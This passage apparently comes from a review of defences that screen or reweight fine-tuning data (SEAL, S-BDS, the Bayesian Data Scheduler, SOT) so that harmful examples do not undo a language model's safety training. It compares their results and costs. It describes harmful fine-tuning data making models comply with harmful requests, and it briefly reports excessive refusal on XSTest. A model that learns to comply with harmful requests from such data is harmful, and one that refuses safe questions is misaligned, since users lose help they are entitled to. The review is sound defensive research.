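S-BDS beat SEAL by 4.6 and 3.0 points, or roughly 22 and 14 answers. These leads would be about 1.5 and 1.3 standard errors if the results were independent. But all the models answered the same questions, so the uncertainty from the choice of questions is probably smaller than this calculation assumes. Shi and colleagues used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. SEAL's 64.67% may also be an error, because it is the only safe rate that does not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 466.

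Five clinicians checked GPT-4's safety judgments on 480 answers, 40 from each of the 12 models. Two of them labelled each answer as safe or unsafe without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settled disagreements. Their labels matched GPT-4's in 88.8% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower for S-BDS (90.0% on Llama 3.1 and 85.0% on Qwen3) than for SEAL (95.0% and 92.5%). The difference is only five answers, so it could easily be chance. But the clinicians' labels differed from GPT-4's on one S-BDS answer in eight, which is enough to hide or create a lead of three or four points. Shi and colleagues do not report what share of each method's answers the clinicians judged safe, which would have been a useful check.

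The S-BDS paper credits the gain to the entropy term, which spreads the weights more evenly. But S-BDS also differs from SEAL in how strongly the candidate losses drive the ranker at each stage of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the entropy term. Running S-BDS without that term would isolate it. Training on exactly the 20,000 rewritten candidates would also show how much a perfect ranker could gain on this data.

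### SEAL's mixture, scored by loss

Xiao and colleagues ran two experiments in which they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on RedOrca, the mixture of SlimOrca and red-teaming dialogues from SEAL's main test. The outer objective used BlueOrca, the safe instructions from SlimOrca, in one experiment and preference pairs from HH-RLHF in the other. The table gives the average loss over four runs, so lower is better.

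| Method | BlueOrca | RedOrca, with BlueOrca as outer data | HH-RLHF | RedOrca, with HH-RLHF as outer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates, no outer data | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 2.07 |
| Direct mixing, half and half | 0.88 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 1.77 |
| Random selection | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 1.63 |
| LESS | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 1.75 |
| DSIR | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 1.67 |
| Bilevel selection | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 1.72 |
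| Bilevel selection, 10% of answers regenerated | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 1.45 |
| Bilevel selection, lowest-ranked 10% regenerated | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.37 |

Bilevel selection has a lower outer loss than all four simpler baselines and direct mixing, and the gaps are larger than the variation between runs. On BlueOrca, for example, the standard deviation is 0.006 for bilevel selection and 0.010 for direct mixing. The gain is small in practice, since lowering the loss from 0.88 to 0.85 raises the typical probability per token from 41.5% to 42.7%.

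The setup of the comparison with direct mixing also favours the bilevel method. The bilevel algorithm trains the model on the safe set and the candidates together, and Xiao and colleagues set the penalty so that the candidates have 10% of the total weight in the first epoch, 20% in the second and 30% in the third (less still if the weights are plain softmax shares), whereas direct mixing gave them 50%. A model trained with more weight on safe instructions should predict them better, with or without a ranker. The natural control would have been direct mixing with the candidates at 10 to 30%. This control is especially important because the theorem in the same paper guarantees an advantage over direct mixing only when the candidates' weight exceeds a threshold.

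The two halves of the table are also inconsistent. Training on all the candidates does not use the outer data, so its loss on RedOrca should be the same in both experiments, but it is 1.27 in one and 2.07 in the other. Random selection shows a similar difference. The experiments must therefore differ in something besides the outer data, so only comparisons within each half are reliable.

These numbers show that the algorithm lowers the quantity it was designed to lower, but they don't measure how the model behaves, so they don't establish that it is safe.

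The losses help explain SEAL's original success. A model trained on all the candidates had a loss of 0.94 on BlueOrca and 1.27 on RedOrca. If the SlimOrca answers in RedOrca are about as predictable as those in BlueOrca, the red-teaming dialogues must have an average loss of roughly 2.6. The memory-saving version of SEAL comes close to sorting examples by loss, which would then put most of these dialogues at the bottom of the ranking.

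### Keeping the question and replacing the answer

A ranker that discards a bad answer also discards its question. Xiao and colleagues point out that this makes the remaining questions less varied. It also has a drawback for safety, because a provider would want to keep examples that pair a dangerous question with a good refusal.

Their extension keeps some of the questions and, every 500 steps, has the current model write new answers to them, which replace the original answers in training. If a question has several new answers, each gets a weight proportional to the probability that the model now assigns to it, similar to the loss-based weighting that Xiao and Chen analysed. The algorithm approximates this weight with the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. This avoids solving a new two-level problem each time the answers change. In the safety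 experiments, the model wrote only one new answer per question, so there were no alternative answers to weight against each other.

The best version regenerates answers for the 10% of questions that the ranker currently places lowest. It reduced the loss on RedOrca from 1.25 to 1.02. Part of that reduction may occur simply because a model usually has low loss on text it wrote itself. If the measured set includes the regenerated answers, an average drop of 2.3 in their losses would explain the full 0.23 reduction. A drop that large is plausible because their original losses were among the highest. This effect can't explain the drop on BlueOrca from 0.85 to 0.82.

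The method doesn't check whether regenerated answers are safe. It relies on the current model to refuse dangerous questions, which a safety-trained model usually does at the start of fine-tuning. If harmful candidates have already made the model less safe, it may answer instead and then train on its own harmful reply. Counting refusals among the regenerated answers would show how often this happens.

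### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, reach almost the same weights from a different starting point. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler treats the weights and the model's parameters as unknown quantities and asks which values are probable given the two data sets. A model is more probable if it fits the safe set well, and a weight is more probable if it goes to examples that such a model also fits. In the notation used for SEAL, the logarithm of that probability is, up to a constant,

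$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(\theta;s_i)-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\big[\ell(\theta;c_j)-\ell(\hat\theta;c_j)\big]+\log p(\theta,\omega),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is a model that fits only the weighted candidates and the last term is the prior, which expresses beliefs held before seeing the data.

Apart from the prior, this is SEAL's penalised objective with the sign reversed. When the safe and candidate sets are the same size, it corresponds to a penalty strength of $\gamma=0.5$, whereas SEAL never used a value above 0.09. The scheduler draws likely values by taking gradient steps on this expression and adding a little random noise to each, a technique called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Hu and colleagues assume that $\ell(\hat\theta;c_j)$ is close to zero, the same shortcut that removes SEAL's auxiliary model. The scheduler's update is therefore SEAL's memory-saving update plus noise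 and any prior.

The larger difference between the methods is that the scheduler, unlike SEAL, keeps the model it trained on the safe set and the weighted candidates, so there is no keep fraction to choose.

In the main test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and 90% came from SST-2, a dataset of sentences labeled positive or negative. The safe set contained 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. A moderation model rated the fine-tuned models' replies to 1,000 new harmful instructions. It rated 33.7% of replies harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% after fine-tuning with the scheduler. With the scheduler, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.6% when the harmful share of the fine-tuning examples rose from 30% to 90%.

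Ordinary fine-tuning is a weak comparison here because that baseline was trained on the safe set first and the customer's data afterwards, so the later training could undo the effect of the earlier training. A smaller experiment gives a better comparison by training on both data sets together, with and without weights. With 30% harmful candidates, 11.2% of replies were harmful without weights and 1.2% with them, while task accuracy was 93.7% and 93.3%. Direct mixing therefore accounts for most of the protection, but the weights removed about 100 of the remaining 112 harmful replies. Among these studies, this is the clearest evidence that per-example weights add something to direct mixing, although it covers only one task and one proportion of harmful data.

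The data also make it a better test of whether the weights depend on an example's harmfulness or its source. The safe set and the harmful candidates both came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers about harmful topics, while the harmless candidates came from elsewhere. A method that favoured examples from the same source as the safe set would therefore have promoted the harmful ones. DSIR, which selects examples by matching vocabulary, appears to have done this. After DSIR's selection, 56.1% of replies were harmful, compared with 33.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and DSIR also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the other three tasks.

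A method could also succeed on SST-2 just by singling out examples with high loss, because the harmless answers are short labels that a model soon learns to predict almost perfectly, while the harmful answers are prose. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, the scheduler reduced harmful replies from 40.7% to 2.3%. This result is more convincing because the harmless answers there are prose too.

Hu and colleagues also trained a network with 125 million parameters to produce the weights from the text. After training on SST-2, the network assigned weights, without retraining, to a mixture based on AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic. Of the fine-tuned model's replies, 2.8% were harmful. This directly tests whether one ranker can be reused for several customers, but the harmless answers in both data sets are labels, so the network could have succeeded by distinguishing labels from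 prose.

Some other results are harder to interpret. Adding a bell-shaped prior raised harmful replies from 1.2% to between 20.1% and 21.8%, even when the curve was so wide that it should hardly have constrained the weights. Replacing the softmax with unconstrained weights made the weights collapse, giving 16.5% harmful replies and zero task accuracy. On XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, the scheduler's model fully refused 21.2% of the safe questions, but Hu and colleagues give no figure for another model on that test.

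They fairly criticise SEAL for needing a keep fraction, since a provider cannot know how much of an upload is harmful. But they did not run SEAL, so their paper does not show which method works better.

### Weights from distances

SOT measures how close the candidates are to known safe and harmful examples. It runs each example through the original safety-trained model and takes the last layer's internal state at the final token, a list of numbers that partly reflects the meaning of the text. The distance between two examples is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists.

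Optimal transport turns these distances between examples into a distance between data sets. Picture each candidate as a pile of sand whose size is its weight $w_i$, and each of the $R$ reference examples as a hole that must receive $1/R$ of the sand. The distance is the lowest total cost of filling the holes:

$$\mathrm{OT}(w,\text{ref})=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j T_{ij}=w_i,\quad\sum_i T_{ij}=\frac1R.$$

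$T_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from candidate $i$ to reference $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. SOT chooses the weights that minimize

$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{OT}(w,\text{safe})-\kappa\,\mathrm{OT}(w,\text{harmful}),$$

with $\kappa=0.5$. The first part pulls the weighted candidates towards the safe examples, and the second pushes them away from the harmful ones.

Suppose there are two safe examples, and each must receive half the total weight. Candidates A and B are both 0.1 from the first safe example and 0.9 from the second, while C is 0.9 from the first and 0.1 from the second. If the candidates have equal weights, A and B together hold two thirds of the weight, so some of it must move to the farther safe example, and the average distance is 0.23. Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 reduce the average to 0.1 because all the weight goes to the nearer safe example. If B is also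 only 0.2 from a harmful example and the others are 0.8 from it, the push away from harmful examples moves B's weight to A, which leaves A and C with half each. As in the two-level problem, an example's weight depends on the other candidates.

SOT needs no inner training loop because the distances in $C$ come from a frozen model and don't change with the data weights. A program can therefore find the best transport plan with repeated matrix operations and then adjust the weights by gradient descent. The drawback is that SOT measures what an example resembles rather than how training on it affects the model, and capturing that effect was the reason for posing a two-level problem.

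Wang and colleagues mixed 4,500 task examples with 500 red-teaming dialogues. The selection methods kept 80% of the mixture, and SOT also weighted the examples it kept. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rated replies to 1,000 new red-teaming prompts, and the table gives the percentage it rated harmful.

| Model and task | Standard | Random | DSIR | Bayesian scheduler | SEAL | SOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
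| Llama 3.1, SlimOrca | 42.6 | 36.0 | 23.5 | 64.8 | 36.1 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1, AG News | 29.1 | 23.9 | 9.0 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1, MetaMathQA | 37.1 | 39.9 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 29.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 40.3 | 48.2 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, LegalBench-QA | 25.9 | 28.8 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 30.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3, SlimOrca | 64.9 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3, AG News | 62.6 | 64.4 | 30.0 | 37.0 | 65.9 | 23.9 |
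| Qwen3, MetaMathQA | 67.0 | 67.1 | 28.1 | 63.0 | 29.9 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3, GSM8K | 66.5 | 66.5 | 24.2 | 56.2 | 65.4 | 23.1 |

SEAL did badly in these tests. Counting those on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 as well, it gave fewer harmful replies than standard fine-tuning in only 8 of 17 cases. With Llama 3 on SlimOrca, which is close to SEAL's original test setting, 42.0% of replies were harmful, against 23.8% for standard fine-tuning. The exception was Qwen3 on MetaMathQA, where SEAL more than halved the harmful replies. DSIR was safer than SEAL in all 17 cases, the reverse of what both Shen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found. Some of DSIR's advantage may come from lighter training. Fine-tuning on its SlimOrca selection took about half as long as on the others, which suggests that it picked short examples.

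### How Wang and colleagues set SEAL up

The appendix explains part of this. SEAL ran with its default settings and received 50 safe examples from the customer's task. SOT received the same kind of safe examples plus 5,000 harmful ones. Shen and colleagues had given SEAL 112,000 safe examples.

The harmful examples help SOT, but they account for little of its lead over SEAL. Using only the pull towards the 50 safe examples, SOT's harmful rate on SlimOrca with Llama 3.1 was 22.4%, compared with 19.7% for the full method and 36.1% for SEAL. Fifty examples are evidently enough to measure distances in a frozen model, but they are much less suitable for SEAL because its main model has to train on them. If SEAL made three passes over 5,000 candidates and drew one safe example at each step, as in its published schedule, the main model would see every safe example about 300 times, compared with about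 three times in the original experiment. After 300 repetitions, the model may have memorised those answers, and its loss on other text would then be a poor measure of safety.

The ranker may also have had too little training. Its training took about five minutes, while the final fine-tuning on 4,000 examples took 34 minutes for two passes. At the same speed per example, five minutes would cover only about 600 of the 5,000 candidates. In the memory-saving version, drawing an example lowers that example's parameter and slightly raises the others, so a ranker trained on only 600 candidates would mostly put those 600 at the bottom, whatever they contained. This is a guess from the timings, and larger batches could have made the ranker faster.

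Wang and colleagues also plotted the share of harmful examples each method would remove as it discarded more of the data. SEAL's curve was nearly flat. Discarding 20% of the data at random would remove about 20% of the harmful examples, so SEAL did worse than chance, which a short training run does not fully explain. If sorting by loss separates SlimOrca from red-teaming dialogues as well as Xiao and colleagues' figures imply, a working SEAL ranker should have done far better on this mixture. The result is therefore good evidence that SEAL can fail with few safe examples and default settings, but weak evidence about how it performs with the large safe set its designers intended. Running it again with a few thousand safe examples would quickly settle that question.

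### Other comparisons from 2026

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) selects individual tokens to train on instead of whole examples, and uses SEAL as its baseline. As the harmful share of the data rose from 30% to 70%, SEAL's three test scores fell from 67.2 to 58.0, from 63.4 to 59.9, and from 54.1 to 51.3. Some decline is unavoidable when the share of data removed is fixed. If SEAL kept its usual 80%, even a perfect ranker would leave a training set that was 12.5% harmful when the original data was 30% harmful, and 62.5% harmful when it was 70% harmful. The paper reports better safety for its token-level method, which can drop the damaging part of an example and keep the rest.

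Two further papers share the title *DataShield*, and both use SEAL as a baseline on fine-tuning data that looks harmless. The June 2026 *DataShield* tests each method's ranking by fine-tuning one model on the 1,000 examples ranked most damaging and another on the 1,000 ranked least damaging. A good ranking should produce an unsafe model from the first set and a safe one from the second. Its own method, which measures how far an example shifts the model's internal state towards compliance, was best at finding damaging examples in most settings. The July 2026 *DataShield* adds random controls to check whether a method's gains come only from training on fewer examples. The medical results suggest that every study in this field needs that control.

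### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from what the safe set resembles. The effect is clearest with DSIR because it only counts words. When Wang and colleagues took the safe set from the customer's task, DSIR kept the task data, dropped the red-teaming dialogues and came close to SOT. When Hu and colleagues used answers to harmful requests as the safe set, DSIR kept the harmful examples, and the model was less safe than with no selection. DSIR also scored worst in Xiao and colleagues' test with HH-RLHF, whose conversations resemble the red-teaming dialogues.

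SOT has the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues replaced its 50 task examples with general safety data from BeaverTails, harmful replies rose from 19.7% to 54.3%, well above the 42.6% of standard fine-tuning. This case is realistic because a provider's trusted data often consists of refusals. Weights based on loss worked much better with such a safe set in Hu and colleagues' experiments, presumably because a model just trained on refusals has a high loss on harmful answers, even when the questions resemble those in the safe set.

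SEAL's results also seem to depend on how much the harmful candidates stand out. Red-teaming dialogues differ from SlimOrca in tone, format and predictability. The harmful medical candidates stand out less because all the medical candidates began as doctors' replies on one website, although a language model had rewritten most of them. SEAL's lead over random selection was 9 to 17 points on the original safety tests with Llama 3 and Merlinite, but only 1 to 2 points on the medical ones. Win rates and safe rates are different scales, but the drop is still large.

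A ranker that is only fairly good may also bring little benefit. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, 100 explicitly harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. If the candidate set held 500 such examples, a ranker that caught 80% of them would still leave 100. Red-teaming dialogues are milder than the examples in those experiments, so it probably takes more of them to make a model unsafe, but safety still probably doesn't rise in proportion to the share of harmful data caught. Two rankers of similar quality could then produce models that differ greatly in safety, which would fit SEAL's erratic scores on Qwen3.

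Finally, researchers know their own method best and tune it most carefully. The Bayesian Data Scheduler gave about 1% harmful replies in the paper that introduced it, but between 13% and 65% in the tests by Wang and colleagues. In their test on SlimOrca with Llama 3.1, it did worse than using no defence. SEAL also did better in its own paper than in other researchers' tests. All the tests described here, including the favourable ones, were run by people with a method to promote.

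## What do the gains cost in task performance and computing time?

A provider that uses a ranker has to choose the keep fraction, the share of top-ranked examples that goes into the final fine-tuning. If it also trains on trusted data, it has to choose how much weight those data get. Either choice can make the model safer but worse at its task. Training the ranker also takes computing time, sometimes more than the fine-tuning itself.

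### How much of the data to keep

Shen and colleagues varied the keep fraction when fine-tuning Merlinite-7B on RedOrca, their mixture of SlimOrca instructions and red-teaming dialogues. They trained one ranker with Pythia-2.8B and another with Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). The table shows gains in win rate over ordinary fine-tuning on all the data. The safety gain is the average across Anthropic HH and HEx-PHI, and the task gain is for SlimOrca.

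| Selection | Safety gain (points) | Task gain (points) | Ranker training (hours) | Final fine-tuning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL 20%, Pythia ranker | 14.5 | 4.7 | 14 | 3 |
| SEAL 20%, Phi-3 ranker | 14.2 | 3.3 | 20 | 3 |
| Random 20% | 15.2 | 2.9 | none | 3 |
| SEAL 80%, Pythia ranker | 15.7 | 4.8 | 14 | 13 |
| SEAL 80%, Phi-3 ranker | 19.1 | 5.8 | 20 | 13 |
| Random 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 | none | 13 |
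| All the data | 0 | 0 | none | 16 |

Ranking improves safety most when the provider discards little data. When the provider keeps 80% of the data, SEAL beats random selection by 10.7 points with one ranker and 14.1 with the other. At 20%, ranking shows no safety benefit. Random selection scores slightly higher than both rankers, but the differences are well within chance, since the gap between two of these safety averages has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points.

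A random 20% of RedOrca has the same proportion of red-teaming dialogues as the full mixture, about 4,400 of 22,400 examples, so its safety gain has to come from training on less data. Three passes over the 20% selection take 1,050 steps, compared with 5,250 for the full mixture. With an 80% selection, training takes 4,200 steps, which is apparently long enough for the red-teaming dialogues to make the model less safe if they remain in the data.

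In the table, keeping 80% of the data produced models at least as safe as keeping 20% did with both rankers, and with the Phi-3 ranker the larger selection was 4.9 points better. These results don't support Shen and colleagues' view that a small keep fraction is the conservative choice because it is more likely to exclude harmful examples. HH also rewards helpfulness, which may improve with longer training.

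None of the selections reduced task performance compared with training on everything. But all six gains depend on the same reference model, so they would all be inflated if that model's training run happened to turn out badly. Keeping 20% of the data instead of 80% lowered the task gain by 2.5 points with the Phi-3 ranker, 2.1 with random selection and 0.1 with the Pythia ranker. SlimOrca is an easy test for small selections because its examples cover general instruction-following, and a model may learn nearly as much from a fifth of them as from the whole set. If a customer's examples each contained a different fact about its products, keeping only 20% would discard most of those facts.

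For general instruction data, though, random selection is a strong alternative. Keeping a random 20% of the data took three hours in total. SEAL with the Pythia ranker, keeping 80%, took 27 hours and gained another 0.5 points on safety and 1.9 on the task, but both differences could be due to chance. With the Phi-3 ranker, it took 33 hours and gained another 3.9 points on safety and 2.9 on the task, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

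In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, the paper that introduced SOT, SEAL did worse when only a small share of the data was kept. SOT's combined score for safety and helpfulness stayed near 0.8 out of 1 as the share kept varied from 10% to 90%, and its lead over SEAL grew as that share fell. SEAL had only 50 safe examples in that test, and its ranker found almost none of the harmful data.

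### When the cut matches the harmful share

Keeping 80% of the data suited the main tests of SEAL and S-BDS unusually well, because the 20% discarded nearly matched the harmful share. Red-teaming dialogues make up 19.6% of RedOrca (22,000 of 112,000), and in the medical test, Shi and colleagues put 5,000 high-risk answers (20%) among 25,000 candidates. A provider fine-tuning on a customer's file would not know the harmful share, so it could not choose the cut to match.

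Suppose a share $h$ of the candidates is harmful and the provider discards a share $d$. With a perfect ranker, the harmful share of the remaining data is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h-d}{1-d}\right),$$

and the fraction of harmless examples lost is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{d-h}{1-h}\right).$$

The next table applies these formulas to 10,000 candidates with an 80% keep fraction. The last column is for an imperfect ranker that places a harmful example below a harmless one in 90% of random pairs. That column assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

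| Harmful share | Harmful examples before the cut | Harmful examples left, perfect ranker | Harmless examples lost, perfect ranker | Harmful examples left, imperfect ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0 | 1,500 | about 100 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | about 670 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 | about 2,170 |

If 5% of the data is harmful, discarding the lowest-ranked 20% removes 16% of the harmless examples, even with a perfect ranker. This may not matter much when the data are repetitive. When Shen and colleagues discarded 10% of an entirely harmless candidate set, SEAL's task win rate fell by 0.2 points, which they attributed to the smaller data set. If 40% of the data is harmful, no ranker can make the 20% cut safe, because even a perfect one leaves a quarter of the selection harmful. A perfect ranker avoids both errors only when 20% of the data is harmful, so tests with that share show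 the method at its best.

The share of unsafe answers in a real collection can be far above 20%. Only about 28% of the original medical answers that Shi and colleagues started from counted as relatively safe. If a provider ranked that collection and kept the top 80%, at least 65% of the remaining answers would still fall short of that standard, even with a perfect ranker.

Estimating the harmful share is much easier than finding every harmful example. A provider could have reviewers grade 400 randomly chosen candidates. If 20% were harmful, the estimate would have a standard error of two percentage points. The provider could then discard a somewhat larger share than estimated to allow for the ranker's mistakes.

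Keeping every example and relying on the weights works only if the weights differ sharply. On SlimOrca with Llama 3.1, 42.6% of replies were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning. Using SOT's weights on all the examples reduced this to 37.7%, whereas dropping the lowest-weighted examples and training on the rest without weights reduced it to 20.5%. Harmful examples had an average weight of 0.77 and the rest 1.01, so weighting lowered the harmful examples' share of the total weight only from 10% to 7.8%. The weights' ranking was accurate enough to choose which examples to drop, but the weights were too similar to reduce harmful replies much on their own.

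### How heavily to weight the safety data

Shi and colleagues also tested what happens when the final fine-tuning includes unscreened task data. They combined the 25,000 clinician-reviewed answers with the 20,000 candidates that S-BDS selected and called the result safety data. The task data were another 50,000 unscreened answers from the same website. With safety weight $r$, the final training minimizes

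$$r\,L_{\text{safety data}}(\theta)+(1-r)\,L_{\text{task data}}(\theta).$$

Each training example came from the safety data with probability $r$ and from the task data otherwise. Every run started from the same safety-trained model and took the same number of steps.

| Model and measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, safe rate | 37.98 | 42.71 | 55.58 | 64.16 | 74.68 |
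| Llama 3.1 8B, health score | 19.94 | 20.51 | 21.28 | 20.10 | 19.80 |
| Qwen3 8B, safe rate | 69.74 | 71.89 | 78.54 | 82.62 | 86.27 |
| Qwen3 8B, health score | 33.46 | 33.89 | 34.20 | 33.19 | 33.02 |

Safety rises as the weight on safety data increases, while medical ability peaks at a weight of 0.5 for both models. Shi and colleagues explain that the safety data still teach medicine, so a moderate amount makes answers safer without limiting what the model learns. Beyond 0.5, fewer of the fixed number of training steps go to the broader task data. Variety may also contribute to the peak, because an even mixture uses the whole collection and a weight of 0 or 1 uses only about half. The health score also deducts points for some kinds of bad advice, so safer answers can raise it directly.

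The peak is small, with health scores varying by only 1.5 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen3. Each result comes from a single training run. Both models show the same pattern, so the peak is less likely to be due to chance, but its exact position is uncertain. The safety gains are much larger. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 lowers Llama's health score by 1.5 points and raises its safe rate by 19.1 points. For Qwen3, the health score falls by 1.2 points and the safe rate rises by 7.7.

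Most answers received a harm score of 2, for cautious general help, and few received a 1, for refusals, so the models did not become safer by refusing more. As the safety weight rose, Llama's answers moved mainly from 3 to 2. The loss in medical ability was probably small because the safety data answer medical questions. Safety data made up of refusals would teach almost no medicine, so a safety weight of 1 could then reduce medical ability far more.

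The mixture also affects safety more than the ranker does. For Llama, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the safe rate by 8.6 points, while S-BDS beat random selection by 6.4 points in the main medical test. Because the weight is a fixed ratio between two data sets, this experiment mostly tests direct mixing. Shi and colleagues did not repeat it with the reviewed answers alone or with randomly chosen candidates, so it does not show how much the 20,000 selected answers contributed.

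### Computing time

Shen and colleagues measured running times on four NVIDIA A6000 GPUs. Ordinary fine-tuning of Merlinite took 16 hours. When SEAL kept 80% of the data, it took 27 hours with the Pythia ranker and 33 with the Phi-3 ranker, or 1.7 and 2.1 times as long. When it kept 20%, it took 17 hours with the Pythia ranker, which Shen and colleagues note is close to the time without selection. Training the Pythia ranker used 28.3 gigabytes of memory per GPU and training the Phi-3 ranker used 34.1, compared with 27.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

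Ranker training is slow partly because the model trains on a safe example for every candidate. Two passes over RedOrca and an equally large safe set process 448,000 examples, while ordinary fine-tuning with three passes over RedOrca processes 336,000. The difference was larger for Llama 3, where the ranker processed 672,000 examples in three passes and the final fine-tuning processed 179,200 in two. These figures are for the memory-saving version. The full algorithm would also train an auxiliary model on every candidate, adding roughly 50% to the computation.

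S-BDS ran on a single RTX 5090 GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. Ranker training and final fine-tuning together took 7.3 hours for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.4 for Qwen3 8B. These totals are lower than SEAL's mainly because the candidate set was less than a quarter of the size. Shi and colleagues don't report the time for ordinary fine-tuning, but it can be estimated from the number of examples processed. S-BDS processes 210,000, with 150,000 in the ranker and 60,000 in three passes over the 20,000 selected answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 25,000 candidates would process 75,000, so S-BDS probably takes nearly three times as long.

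Xiao and colleagues report a much smaller overhead. They ran their experiments on an H100 processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. They measured the times in a test of answer quality rather than safety, with OpenOrca as the outer data.

| Method | Pythia-1B, 9,600 examples (hours) | Llama 3 8B, 56,000 examples (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mixing | 0.24 | 10.53 |
| DSIR | 0.27 | 11.23 |
| Bilevel selection | 0.31 | 11.75 |
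| Bilevel selection, one new answer for 10% of questions | 0.47 | 13.78 |
| Bilevel selection, five new answers for 10% of questions | 0.86 | 30.46 |
| LESS | 0.84 | 28.75 |

For Llama 3, bilevel selection took 12% longer than direct mixing. LESS took more than twice as long as bilevel selection because it has to compute and compare gradients for individual examples. Other gradient methods can be much faster. For example, Reddy and colleagues used a compressed version to score all of Tulu 3 in about an hour.

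SEAL's overhead is 70 to 110%, compared with 12% for Xiao and colleagues' algorithm, largely because SEAL discards the model it trains alongside the weights and fine-tunes another one on the selected examples. Xiao and colleagues' algorithm keeps the jointly trained model as its final one, and direct mixing also has to train on both data sets. Updating the weights takes fairly little extra computation in either case. SEAL's update reuses a loss already computed in the model's training step, while Xiao and colleagues' update needs the candidate's loss again after that step, but no further gradient of the model. A provider willing to use the jointly trained model could therefore avoid most of SEAL's extra computing time.

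Generating new answers can take far more time than learning the weights. For Llama 3, the total time more than doubled with five new answers per question instead of one, but the outer loss fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Xiao and colleagues recommend generating one answer per question.

These timings don't include choosing the keep fraction. A provider can try several fractions with the same ranker, but each fraction needs its own fine-tuning run and safety test. On the hardware that Shen and colleagues used, trying 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% with Merlinite would take about 32 hours, more than training either ranker.

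### Small rankers and reuse

A provider can reduce computing time by training the ranker with a smaller model than the one it wants to fine-tune. Shen and colleagues used two rankers for Merlinite, both trained with smaller models from different families, and at 80% both were far better than random selection. The Phi-3 ranker scored 3.4 points higher on safety than the Pythia ranker, but the difference could be chance. They didn't train a ranker with Merlinite itself, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost in the transfer.

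Shen and colleagues think rankers transfer to other models because safe, high-quality data benefit any model. A simpler explanation is that RedOrca's harmful and harmless examples come from different sources, which almost any language model could tell apart. Transfer may be harder when harmful examples look like harmless ones. Shi and colleagues could have tested this by exchanging the data selected by their separate Llama and Qwen3 medical rankers, but they report no such test.

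A small ranker would save the most time when the model being fine-tuned is very large. If fine-tuning time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 160 hours on the same data and hardware. A ranker that took 14 to 20 hours would add about 9 to 13% to that. None of these papers tests a ranker and a model that differ this much in size.

A provider can also reuse the ranking each time it fine-tunes on the same candidate set. Keeping 80% of the data cuts each Merlinite run from 16 hours to 13, so the time saved covers the training of the Pythia ranker after five runs and the Phi-3 ranker after seven. Reuse could suit a public data set that many teams use, or a company that retrains on the same data whenever it adopts a new model. It is less useful to a fine-tuning service, where each new upload needs its own ranker. Old rankings may also no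 longer apply if the provider revises its safety policy and replaces the safe set, because they depend on which answers the provider trusted.
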